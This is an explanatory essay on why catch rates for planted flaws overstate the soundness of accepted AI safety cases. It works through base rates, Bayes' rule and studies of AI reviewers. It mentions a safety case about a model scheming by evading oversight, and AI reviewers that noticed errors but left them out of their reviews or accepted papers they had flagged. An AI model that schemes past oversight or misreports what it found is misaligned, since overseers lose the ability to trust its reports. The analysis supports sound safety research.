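# Why high catch rates on planted flaws do not show that accepted safety cases are sound

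## What a planted-flaw test measures and what accepting a safety case asserts

A safety case is a document that argues, step by step and from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The organisation that built the system usually writes it, and someone with the power to keep the system out of service reads it and decides whether to accept it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since adopted it, and since 2024 developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to do so too.

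Reviewers of safety cases make mistakes, so it makes sense to test them. One test is to put flaws into some cases on purpose and count how many the reviewer finds. These are called planted (or seeded) flaws, while natural flaws are those that the case's own writers made. A reviewer, whether a person or an AI model, who finds 90 out of 100 planted flaws looks dependable. But someone about to rely on an accepted case needs to know the chance that it is flawed, and the 90 per cent catch rate alone does not give even a rough estimate of that chance.

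### Claims, argument and evidence

Claims in a safety case are statements that are either true or false. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and lower claims support it. Evidence is concrete facts such as test results, specifications and simulations. The argument gives the reasons the evidence supports the claims. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common notation, which draws the case as a tree with the top claim at the root. It uses the broader term "assurance cases", which also covers security and reliability. A safety case for an air traffic control system can run past 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

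A small example comes from Google DeepMind, which has written a safety case arguing that a model is unable to scheme, that is, to pursue goals of its own while hiding this from its developers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the assumptions in that case. Much simplified, the case runs as follows:

- **Main claim:** the model lacks the capability to do unacceptable harm by scheming.
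- **Argument:** such harm takes stealth (getting past oversight) and situational awareness (knowing and using facts about its own circumstances), so a model without these abilities cannot do it.
- **Evidence:** the model does badly on tests of stealth and situational awareness.

The developers further split situational awareness into three components: knowing facts about language models and how people train and oversee them, using those facts towards a goal, and seeking out new facts about the current setting. They treat this list as complete but give no evidence that it is. They also use stealth in humans as a proxy for stealth in an AI system. Good testing does not close gaps like these, because they are in the argument. Even if the testers ran every test properly and reported every number correctly, the argument would still have a gap if situational awareness had a fourth component that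 nobody listed.

Whether such a hole matters depends on how much of the case still holds if the assumption fails. A fatal flaw is one that leaves the main claim unsupported, and a sound case has no fatal flaws. Flaws also fall into classes, such as wrong numbers, omitted hazards and unsupported inferences. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. A reviewer who checks only the evidence would find nothing to object to in such a case.

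### Who reviews the cases and what acceptance permits

In established industries, the developer prepares and reviews the safety case, and then a certification authority accepts or rejects it. The authority counts a case as acceptable if it has no major flaws in reasoning or weaknesses in evidence. This standard, which Yu and colleagues take from the safety engineer Tim Kelly, is close to the definition of a sound case. But the authority usually knows the system much less well than its builders. In a document of several hundred pages, reviewers may also have to work out what the argument is before they can judge it, and some end up reviewing the presentation instead.

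In frontier AI, both parties can belong to the same company. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, an early proposal from 2024, called for developers to be able to explain why their systems were safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published on 28 September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for doing well.) The company writes that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

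*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's review would work. The case covers three layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, sealing off the environment it runs in, and monitoring it in real time. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Next, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check that the case is accurate. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

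Acceptance here means that nobody used the veto, and it allows the training run to start or continue. Most frontier AI safety cases so far have come later. Feakins and colleagues complain that developers tend to write them at deployment, long after the decisions that make a system safe or unsafe, and that the argument is then essentially that the developer looked for problems and found none.

Other proposals would let outsiders decide. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a scheme in which a company must convince third-party auditors before it deploys a model, and must halt development if it cannot. The level of access such auditors would get is unsettled. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI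 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Westover opposes the scheme, partly because nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He also expects commercial pressure to turn acceptance into a stamp of approval. If nobody can write a sound case for such a model, then every case accepted for one is flawed, however high the reviewer's catch rate on planted flaws. Even if Westover is wrong, the quality of the cases submitted matters as much as the quality of the review.

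### How a planted-flaw test works

The procedure is simple:

1. The tester takes an existing document, such as a safety case or a scientific paper.
2. The tester alters it so that it contains a known flaw, and records what the flaw is and where it sits.
3. The reviewer examines the altered document without seeing that record.
4. The tester compares the review with the record and scores a catch if the reviewer identified the flaw.
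5. The number of catches divided by the number of planted flaws gives the catch rate.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 open-access psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure false alarms, and he notes that nobody knows how his mix of errors compares with the mix in real papers.

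The 71 per cent is a flaw catch rate, *c*, the share of individual flaws that the reviewer identifies. Somebody who has to accept or reject whole cases needs the case catch rate, *r*, the share of flawed cases that the reviewer rejects. The two rates can differ widely. Litvak's ten papers had an average of ten errors each, so a reviewer who found most of the errors could still accept all ten papers or reject them all, depending on how serious the errors seemed.

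Much of the method's appeal comes from step 2. Because the tester planted the flaw, nobody has to establish by other means that it is there. But finding out whether an unaltered case is sound takes a reference review, a slower and deeper examination whose verdict is then treated as the truth when scoring the ordinary reviewer.

### The four outcomes

A case is either flawed or sound, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it.

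| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Case is flawed** | Wrong: an unsupported claim goes forward | Right: the share of flawed cases that land here is the case catch rate, *r* |
| **Case is sound** | Right: the share of sound cases that land here is the specificity, *s* | Wrong: the developer loses time on a good case |

Suppose a tester submits 100 cases, each with one planted fatal flaw, and the reviewer rejects 90. The top row then has 10 acceptances and 90 rejections, and the bottom row is empty because the tester submitted no sound cases. A reviewer who rejects everything would have 0 acceptances and 100 rejections in the top row, which is a perfect score.

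Someone relying on an acceptance needs to know what share of the accepted cases, shown in the table's left-hand column, is flawed. This share is the risk after acceptance. Suppose the same reviewer also assesses 100 sound cases. If the reviewer accepts 95 of them, the column holds 105 cases, of which 10 are flawed, a little under one in ten. If the reviewer accepts only 5, the column holds 15 cases, of which 10 are flawed, or two in three. The catch rate is 90 per cent both times. These figures assume equal numbers of flawed and sound cases, so the calculation also needs the real proportion of flawed cases, the base rate *f*.

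OpenAI's veto rule illustrates why the rows need separate measurement. Letting any one of several leaders stop a run should raise the share of both flawed and sound cases that the group stops. A test made up only of flawed cases would measure only the first effect.

The test fills the top row only for planted flaws of the classes the tester thought of, in the proportions the tester chose, and not for flawed cases in general. Litvak's systems would presumably have scored worse if he had planted only omissions, and their pooled score would have been 100 per cent if he had planted none.

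Some tests do include unaltered documents. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark built on astrophysics and machine learning papers, gave AI reviewers 15 clean copies from each field and had a panel judge the problems the reviewers flagged. This improves on counting catches, but the benchmark reports the share of flags that are clearly false, and a decision-maker needs the specificity, which is the share of sound documents that the reviewer accepts. On the machine learning papers, a more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's clearly false flags from 12 to 9 and its total flags from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from about 9 to 13 per cent. An editor could not work out from either percentage how many of the 15 papers the model would have turned down.

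The same figures suggest that a "clean" document, one without planted errors, can still have plenty wrong with it. The panel judged only 12 of those first 131 flags clearly false, though some of the others were ambiguous and many may have been minor. A tester who assumes that unaltered safety cases are sound will therefore sometimes penalise a reviewer for a correct flag.

### A sound case and a true conclusion

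To accept a safety case is to assert that its argument and evidence support its main claim well enough to act on. This differs from asserting that the claim is true, and a review from May 2026 shows that one assertion can be correct when the other is not.

In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic issued a risk report. In one section, it argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any domain. The section had the form of a safety case, with a claim, an argument and evidence that included a survey about use of the model. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section with access to some unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

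Its objections cover all three classes of flaw. Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative one, which is a wrong number. The argument overlooked that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, which is an omitted hazard. The survey was also weak evidence about the overall risk, because its sample was small, its questions and framing were coarse, and METR had earlier found that people answer such surveys with poor calibration. Relying on it was an unsupported inference, and probably the most damaging of the three flaws. The miscounted response is the easiest to plant in a test and, on its own, probably the least important.

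METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but held that Anthropic had not shown this. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key domain.

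This case belongs in the top row of the table, and rejection was the right outcome even though the system was very probably safe in the respect at issue. A run of accepted cases without an accident is therefore weak evidence that those cases were sound, because a model may be harmless only because it lacks the ability to do harm. A reference review also has to judge the argument itself, since checking later whether the system did any harm would have marked METR's objections as a false alarm. A sound case will also sometimes have a false conclusion, because evidence of this kind makes a claim probable, not certain.

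An unsound argument matters even if its conclusion is true, because a developer may reuse it for a stronger model. Anthropic's conclusion held despite the argument's flaws because of outside evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do the work in question. Evidence of that sort weakens as models improve, so a later safety case cannot count on it to make up for the same flaws.

### AI models as reviewers of assurance arguments

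Assurance cases are long and expert reviewers are scarce, which makes AI review attractive. In a November 2025 study, Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, built prompts from them, and had four language models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they also made things up and gave comments too generic to help. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed.

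Its three scores measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, not whether their decisions were correct. A review can have all three qualities and still recommend accepting a case with a fatal flaw, so even perfect scores would not provide a figure for any cell of the table.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed the field for NASA and found 14 works, eight of which described a study of whether the method was effective. Some studies tested a model's knowledge of notation, though the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce what human experts had written. In one of these, the model had to find defeaters, which are considerations that would undermine an argument or rebut its conclusion. It was given 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider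 and fully identified more than half of the defeaters on the experts' list. But such studies used small academic examples from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so a model might have been repeating what it had read. A third group compared models or prompts with one another. Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the studies had demonstrated efficacy. They add that the studies mostly don't address whether an AI reviewer should be compared with an unaided human, a human with a good checklist of defeaters, or something else.

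The models in these works are long out of date, and current ones would very likely write better reviews, but their error rates on safety cases would still need to be measured. More recent work has not measured them either. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, from July 2026, concerns the quality of the objections that models raise, not their verdicts. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that plants flaws in frontier AI safety cases and measures how often reviewers accept flawed cases and reject sound ones. The closest evidence comes from reviews of scientific papers and computer code, where errors are easier to plant and the truth is easier to check. Nobody has tested whether those results carry over to safety cases.

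## Calculating how many accepted cases are flawed

The risk after acceptance depends on the case catch rate *r*, the specificity *s* and the base rate *f*. Suppose 1,000 safety cases arrive for review and half are flawed (*f* = 0.5). The reviewer rejects 95 per cent of the flawed cases (*r* = 0.95) and accepts 90 per cent of the sound ones (*s* = 0.9).

- Of the 500 flawed cases, the reviewer rejects 475 and accepts 25.
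- Of the 500 sound cases, the reviewer accepts 450 and rejects 50.
- That makes 475 accepted cases, of which 25 are flawed, or 5.3 per cent.

Now suppose that 900 of the 1,000 cases are flawed, and the reviewer still catches 95 per cent of flawed cases and accepts 90 per cent of sound ones. The reviewer accepts 45 flawed cases and 90 sound ones, so one accepted case in three is flawed. If only 100 of the 1,000 are flawed, the same reviewer accepts 5 flawed cases and 810 sound ones, so 0.6 per cent of accepted cases are flawed. The risk that an accepted case is flawed therefore differs more than fiftyfold between two sets of cases with the same catch rate.

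### The formula

Flawed cases that the reviewer accepts make up a share *f*(1 − *r*) of all submissions. Sound cases that the reviewer accepts make up a share (1 − *f*)*s*. The risk after acceptance is the flawed share divided by the total:

risk after acceptance = *f*(1 − *r*) / [*f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)*s*]

This calculation applies Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence. Doctors use it to interpret diagnostic tests. A reviewer is in effect a test for flaws, and an acceptance is a negative result. *Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994), a standard source, gives a formula for the negative predictive value, the share of patients with a negative result who are healthy. The probability that an accepted case is flawed is one minus that share.

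Altman and Bland use the example of a liver scan, with counts from a companion note, *Diagnostic tests 1* (1994). The scan was abnormal in 231 of 258 patients with liver disease, a catch rate of 90 per cent, and normal in 54 of 86 patients without it. Of the 81 patients with a normal scan, 27, or a third, had the disease. The later note gives 54/81 as 0.59, but the correct figure is 0.67. Three quarters of the patients in that study had liver disease. In a clinic where only a quarter have it, Altman and Bland calculate that 95 per cent of patients with a normal scan would not have the disease.

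Trusting an acceptance because the catch rate is high is a mistake. Medicine has a mnemonic for the same reasoning, SNOUT, which stands for the rule that a Sensitive test, when Negative, rules OUT the disease. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* says the rule holds only where the disease is fairly rare, and calls it potentially very misleading. For safety cases, the equivalent condition is that most submissions are sound, which nobody can assume without an estimate of *f*.

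The table gives the risk after acceptance for a catch rate of 95 per cent.

| Specificity | 10% of submissions flawed | 50% flawed | 90% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 40% | 1.4% | 11% | 53% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

A specificity of 40 per cent is plausible. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models write programs to check other agents' work, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted only 23 per cent of the valid solutions on one group of tasks.

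### A reviewer who rejects at random

The bottom row of the table describes a reviewer who rejects 95 per cent of all cases at random, without reading them, and accepts the rest. Of 500 flawed and 500 sound cases, this reviewer rejects about 475 of each, so the catch rate is 95 per cent. About 25 cases of each kind are accepted, so half of the accepted cases are flawed, the same share as before the review. With this reviewer, the risk after acceptance equals *f* for any value of *f*.

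A reviewer can therefore catch 95 per cent of planted flaws even if their acceptances give no information about whether a case is sound. Requiring reviewers to name the flaw would expose one who rejects cases without reading them, but not one who reads every case, raises plausible objections to all of them and rejects nearly everything.

Real reviewers can come close to this. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well AI models tell real bibliographic references from fake ones, most of which the researchers had made by altering real entries. One set had 606 fake references and 513 real ones. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, flagged 99.0 per cent of the fakes, while Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 90.6 per cent. But Qwen3-14B also flagged 97.9 per cent of the real references, against 15.4 per cent for Opus. These rates imply that Qwen3-14B passed about 17 references,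 of which about six, or about a third, were fake. Opus passed about 490, of which about 57, or 12 per cent, were fake. Qwen3-14B's approvals were therefore less trustworthy despite its higher catch rate, and its stated confidence did not reveal this, with a median of 95 per cent.

### What an acceptance is worth

The formula is easier to read in odds, which compare the number of flawed cases with the number of sound ones. If 90 per cent of submissions are flawed, the odds are 9 to 1. In odds, the calculation becomes a single multiplication:

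odds of a flaw after acceptance = *f*/(1 − *f*) × (1 − *r*)/*s*

The last term, (1 − *r*)/*s*, is the likelihood ratio of an acceptance. It is the rate at which the reviewer accepts flawed cases divided by the rate at which the reviewer accepts sound ones. The smaller the ratio, the more reassuring the acceptance. At a ratio of 1, an acceptance doesn't change the probability that the case is flawed. Above 1, the reviewer accepts flawed cases more often than sound ones, so an acceptance makes a flaw more likely.

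With *r* at 95 per cent and *s* at 90 per cent, the ratio is 0.05/0.90, or 1/18. Odds of 9 to 1 then become 1 to 2, which is the one-in-three risk in the table. With *s* at 40 per cent the ratio is 1/8, and for the random rejecter it is 0.05/0.05, or 1.

*Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) gives a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.1 is usually strong evidence for ruling out a disease. A reviewer with a 95 per cent catch rate meets this standard only if the specificity is above 50 per cent. A reviewer with a 90 per cent catch rate cannot meet it, because the ratio would be 0.1 even if the reviewer accepted every sound case. Even strong evidence may not be enough, as the example with odds of 9 to 1 shows.

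Since *s* cannot exceed 100 per cent, the ratio cannot fall below 1 − *r*. With a catch rate of 95 per cent, an acceptance can therefore cut the odds of a flaw by a factor of 20 at most. If 90 per cent of submissions are flawed, even a reviewer who never rejected a sound case would accept a pool in which 31 per cent of cases are flawed, barely better than the 33 per cent in the table. Raising the catch rate to 99 per cent would help much more, cutting the odds by another factor of five.

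A very high catch rate can also make up for low specificity. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes a real medical test with a sensitivity of 98 per cent and a specificity of only 16 per cent. Its ratio is 0.02/0.16, or 1/8, the same as for a reviewer with rates of 95 and 40 per cent. But the test also gives 84 per cent of healthy patients a positive result. A safety reviewer with those rates would reject most sound cases, and developers would have a strong reason to look for another reviewer.

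The same arithmetic holds for any accept-or-reject check. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves it for chains of AI systems that check one another's answers, using the inverse ratio, *s*/(1 − *r*). If each check has a ratio of 1, adding more checks does not make an accepted case less likely to be flawed. Two random rejecters in a row would accept only one case in 400, and the accepted cases would be as likely to be flawed as the rejected ones.

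### When good acceptances come from good submissions

A low risk after acceptance may owe little to the reviewer. Kim and colleagues consider a conference where 2 per cent of references are fake. GPT-5.1 catches 84 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 41 per cent of real references, so about 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms. Yet by the formula only about 0.6 per cent of the references it passed would be fake. This is mostly because the people who wrote the references faked so few, since an editor who checked nothing would have a risk of only 2 per cent. If submissions got much worse, approvals would no longer be as accurate.

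Base rates can even reverse the ranking that catch rates suggest. *FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes a system that checks language models' answers about loan agreements, such as whether a borrower has broken the terms. The system works out its own answer from a formula and accepts the model's answer if the two match. The weakest model tested got 76 per cent of answers wrong. The system caught 99.7 per cent of those errors, and 99.0 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct. The strongest model got only 3 per cent wrong. The system caught a smaller share of its errors, 95.6 per cent, but 99.9 per cent of the accepted answers were correct. The specificity, meaning the share of correct answers that the system accepted, was about 95 per cent for both models.

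These results also show that the catch rate may change with the quality of the submissions. Hall and Eiers explain that the figure is lower for the strong model because the few errors it still makes are the hardest to catch. The formula takes *r* and *s* as given, so all three numbers have to describe the same kind of submission. Combining the 95.6 per cent catch rate with the weak model's error rate, for instance, would give a risk of about 13 per cent, when the real figure was 1 per cent. The opposite mistake, measuring *r* on crude flaws and then applying it to the subtle flaws that remain in careful developers' work, is more dangerous for safety cases.

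### From flaws to cases

The formula uses the case catch rate *r*, but planted-flaw tests often report the flaw catch rate *c*. A case can contain several fatal flaws, and it stays flawed if even one remains.

Suppose the developer repairs every flaw that the reviewer finds, and the case is then accepted. Let λ be the average number of fatal flaws in a case at submission. The simplest model assumes that the number varies between cases according to a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The chance that no fatal flaw remains then follows in three steps:

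1. The reviewer misses each flaw with probability 1 − *c*, independently of the others.
2. The number of missed flaws then also has a Poisson distribution, with an average of λ(1 − *c*).
3. A Poisson count with average *m* is zero with probability exp(−*m*), so the chance that no flaw remains is exp(−λ(1 − *c*)).

When *c* is 95 per cent, this chance is 90 per cent if cases have two fatal flaws on average, and 61 per cent if they have ten. For example, 1,000 cases with an average of ten fatal flaws contain 10,000 flaws, and the reviewer misses 500. Because some cases have more than one missed flaw, the 500 are spread over about 393 cases, and the other 607 are sound.

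To fully repair 95 per cent of the cases, the flaw catch rate would have to be 97.4 per cent if cases average two flaws each, and 99.5 per cent if they average ten. With the 71 per cent catch rate of Litvak's best system and his average of ten errors per paper, only about one paper in 18 would be free of errors after repair.

The share of accepted cases that are flawed is no lower if the reviewer rejects every case in which they find a flaw, instead of sending it back for repair. With ten flaws per case on average, almost every flawed case contains one the reviewer can find, so the case catch rate rises to 99.997 per cent. But only about 45 cases in a million are sound to begin with. Even if the reviewer accepts all of those, they accept about 75 cases in a million in total, and 39 per cent of the accepted cases are flawed. The risk is the same as with repair because, in this model, the number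 of flaws the reviewer misses does not depend on the number they find.

### When the assumptions fail

That last property depends on knowing λ. People rarely know it, and a long list of repaired flaws then suggests that λ is high and that more flaws remain. λ also differs between developers. Suppose half of the cases come from careful teams that average one fatal flaw per case, and half from careless teams that average 19. The overall average is still ten, but after a review that catches 95 per cent of flaws, the chance that a case is sound is 95 per cent for the careful teams and 39 per cent for the careless ones. The 61 per cent calculated from the overall average would be badly wrong for both.

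Misses may also cluster. If a reviewer misses every flaw in one case out of 20, perhaps because the subject is unfamiliar, and catches every flaw in the rest, the flaw catch rate is about 95 per cent and only about 5 per cent of cases stay flawed. If the misses are instead spread out so that no case has more than one, a 95 per cent catch rate with ten flaws per case leaves half of the cases flawed. That is the highest share possible with these figures, because the share of cases with a missed flaw cannot exceed the average number of missed flaws per case. The same flaw catch rate is therefore compatible with anything from about 5 to 50 per cent of cases still being flawed, and only scoring whole cases can narrow that range.

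Some evidence suggests that catches are not independent. Kim and colleagues compared fake references that had one defect with those that had several. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 87.7 per cent of those with one defect and 95.2 per cent of those with several. If it had an independent 87.7 per cent chance of catching each defect, it would have caught 98.5 per cent of references with two. A system combining a rule-based tool with GPT-5.4 caught about 95 per cent of both groups, while the rule-based tool alone went from 74.7 to 100 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because several defects often come from a single alteration and the kinds of defect differ between the groups, but independence is still a poor default assumption.

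Whether misses are independent matters most when someone proposes a second review. If every flaw has the same 5 per cent chance of escaping each review, a second review cuts the average number of missed flaws from 0.5 to 0.025 per case, and the chance that a case is sound rises from 61 to 97.5 per cent. But the 5 per cent may be a class of flaw that the reviewer never recognises, in which case the first review would have the same result and the second would catch no more flaws.

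Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models the cases between these extremes. The errors that get past one check are the ones it is worst at detecting, so later checks of the same kind are less likely to catch them. In his example, half of the answers are wrong at the start, and each check passes all of the right answers and, on average, 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Five independent checks would leave 0.24 per cent of accepted answers wrong. With a moderate correlation of 0.3, the figure is 4.7 per cent, about 20 times as high. These figures come from a model, not from measurements of real reviewers, but the mechanism is general. Han advises making the checks different, for instance by using another family of AI models or another source of evidence, before adding more of them.

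Repairs may fail. Correcting a wrong number is easy, but addressing an omitted hazard may require new tests, and a developer under time pressure may reword the claim without closing the gap. Repairs can also create flaws. If cases start with an average of ten flaws, one repair in 20 introduces a new fatal flaw, and nobody reviews the revised case, the chance that a case ends up sound falls from 61 to 38 per cent. Reviewing the revised case in full would catch many of the new flaws, whereas checking only that the developer has answered each comment could miss them all.

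## Reading the catch rate: sample size, scoring and what counts as a catch

The formula needs a value for the case catch rate *r*, and planting flaws is the most practical way to get one because the tester already knows what is wrong. Documents that turned out to be flawed are much harder to use. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAWS* that withdrawal notices for papers often don't specify the error, and that an earlier team needed human annotators to pin down 91 errors in 83 papers. *FLAWS* instead used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write about 13,000 errors into 623 recent machine learning papers. Each error was meant to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. The process can be repeated on new papers once the old ones have entered models' training data.

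The test is also good at ranking reviewers, because they all get the same flaws. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* gave three models the same one-sentence prompt. GPT-5.5 caught 60.5 per cent of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9 per cent. The order was the same on machine learning papers. Gaps that large are informative even if the planted errors differ somewhat from real ones.

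A low catch rate can also be enough to disqualify a reviewer. With a catch rate of 50 per cent, an acceptance at best halves the odds of a flaw. No further measurement can change that, provided the planted flaws were not unusually hard. The flaws in *FLAWS* were unusually hard, because Xi and colleagues discarded any error that the model that wrote it judged too easy or could find again. This left 7 per cent of GPT-5's errors. A low score on those shows weakness on hard errors but is weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

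### How many flaws a test needs

Suppose a tester plants one fatal flaw in each of 60 safety cases and the reviewer rejects 57 of them. The measured catch rate is 95 per cent, but another 60 flaws of the same kinds would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 per cent of repeated tests. Here the interval runs from about 86 to 99 per cent.

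These figures come from an exact calculation. The usual shortcut uses the central limit theorem (CLT) to approximate the distribution of results with a bell curve. Here it gives a range from 89 to just over 100 per cent, but a catch rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the shortcut for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

An interval of 86 to 99 per cent for the catch rate means the miss rate could be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent, and the risk after acceptance depends on the miss rate. If half of all submissions are flawed and the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of sound cases, the share of accepted cases that are flawed could be as low as 1 per cent or as high as 13 per cent.

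A perfect score leaves uncertainty too. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* flaws is (1 − *m*)^*n*. A reviewer who misses 4.9 per cent of flaws would still catch all 60 about one time in 20, so a score of 60 out of 60 is compatible with a miss rate of about 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible miss rate after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of flaws. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 per cent requires catching 299 flaws without a miss, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is below 0.05. If the reviewer misses one flaw, the test needs 473 flaws in total.

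A small test can also mislead because of which flaws happen to be in it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked AI models to spot answers that cite an internet standard after a newer one has replaced it. The models worked either without a record of replacements or with one that was missing some entries. In a pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the flaws missing from the record when it worked without the record, and 10 when it had the record. In the main test, it caught 17 without the record and 9 with it. Shah and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the pilot and the main test to which entries were missing.

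### Many flaws in few documents

Testers often plant many flaws in each document, as Litvak did with 100 errors in 10 papers. A single paper that a reviewer finds hard to follow can cause several misses, so the test provides less information than the count of 100 suggests. A standard correction divides the number of flaws by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of flaws per document and ρ is the correlation between results within a document. With ten flaws per paper and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 100 flaws provide about as much information as 36 in separate papers. With a correlation of 1, each paper counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains. Testers who don't know the correlation can calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly drawing whole documents at random from their sample, as *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing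 language models, does. Results from running a reviewer several times on the same flaws need the same adjustment, because the repeats add no new flaws.

Correcting for errors that share a paper sometimes makes little difference. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted about 12 errors in each of 15 astrophysics papers and calculated its intervals by resampling whole papers. For Claude Opus 4.7 with a long, structured prompt, the margin of error was 9.1 percentage points either way, compared with a little over 7 if the errors had been independent. For GPT-5.5 with the same prompt, it was 6.6 points, no wider than under independence. These margins are uncertain because 15 papers are too few to estimate well how much papers differ, and planting another hundred errors in the same papers would hardly help.

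For safety cases, the cleanest design is one fatal flaw per case, which also measures *r* directly. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent would then take at least 299 different cases. Probably fewer frontier AI safety cases than that exist, so a tester would have to reuse cases with different flaws and accept a wider interval.

### From noticing a flaw to rejecting the case

For a flaw to stop a case, the reviewer has to notice it, report it and judge it serious, and the decision-maker has to act on the report. Suppose the reviewer notices 95 per cent of fatal flaws, reports 90 per cent of those and judges 90 per cent of the reported ones serious, and the decision-maker acts on 95 per cent of the serious ones. The case catch rate is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 73 per cent. With half of submissions flawed and a specificity of 90 per cent, the risk after acceptance would be 23 per cent.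 Using the reviewer's 95 per cent noticing rate as *r* would give 5 per cent instead.

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) provides rare evidence on the gap between noticing an error and reporting it, because the AI reviewer it tests keeps a log while it reads. The researchers gave the system altered versions of 115 papers, each with one planted reasoning error. Its final reviews mentioned 27 per cent of the errors, against 21 per cent for the best rival system. The researchers then examined a sample of 50 missed errors of each type. For overstated conclusions, the log had recorded the problem in 44 per cent of the sampled misses, but the review listed other weaknesses instead, such as missing baselines. The reviews also mentioned 27 per cent of all the overstated conclusions, so the system had apparently noticed about 59 per cent of them and reported fewer than half of those it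 noticed.

Other errors never reached the log. In about half of the sampled misses where the planted error was an altered number, the system had not checked the number against the table or figure. Passing the whole log to the decision-maker might recover problems that were logged but not reported, though it would mean more reading. It would not reveal errors in numbers the system never checked, so those need a different remedy.

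Instructions also affect what gets reported. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) had AI models act as judges in court cases where a lawyer's material contained a planted error. The models adopted the error in 2.9 per cent of rulings, but named and corrected it in only 9 per cent. Stating their duty explicitly raised the correction rate to 25 per cent. In the remaining rulings, the models may have noticed the error and ignored it, or reached the right answer from memory without noticing it. A safety reviewer who silently works around an error leaves it in the safety case for the next reader.

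A reported flaw may not affect the verdict. *BadScientist* (2025) found that AI reviewers sometimes raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a high enough score to be accepted. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, examined scores, error detection and final decisions together. He had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review submissions to a machine learning conference, and planted 145 errors in 55 of the manuscripts.

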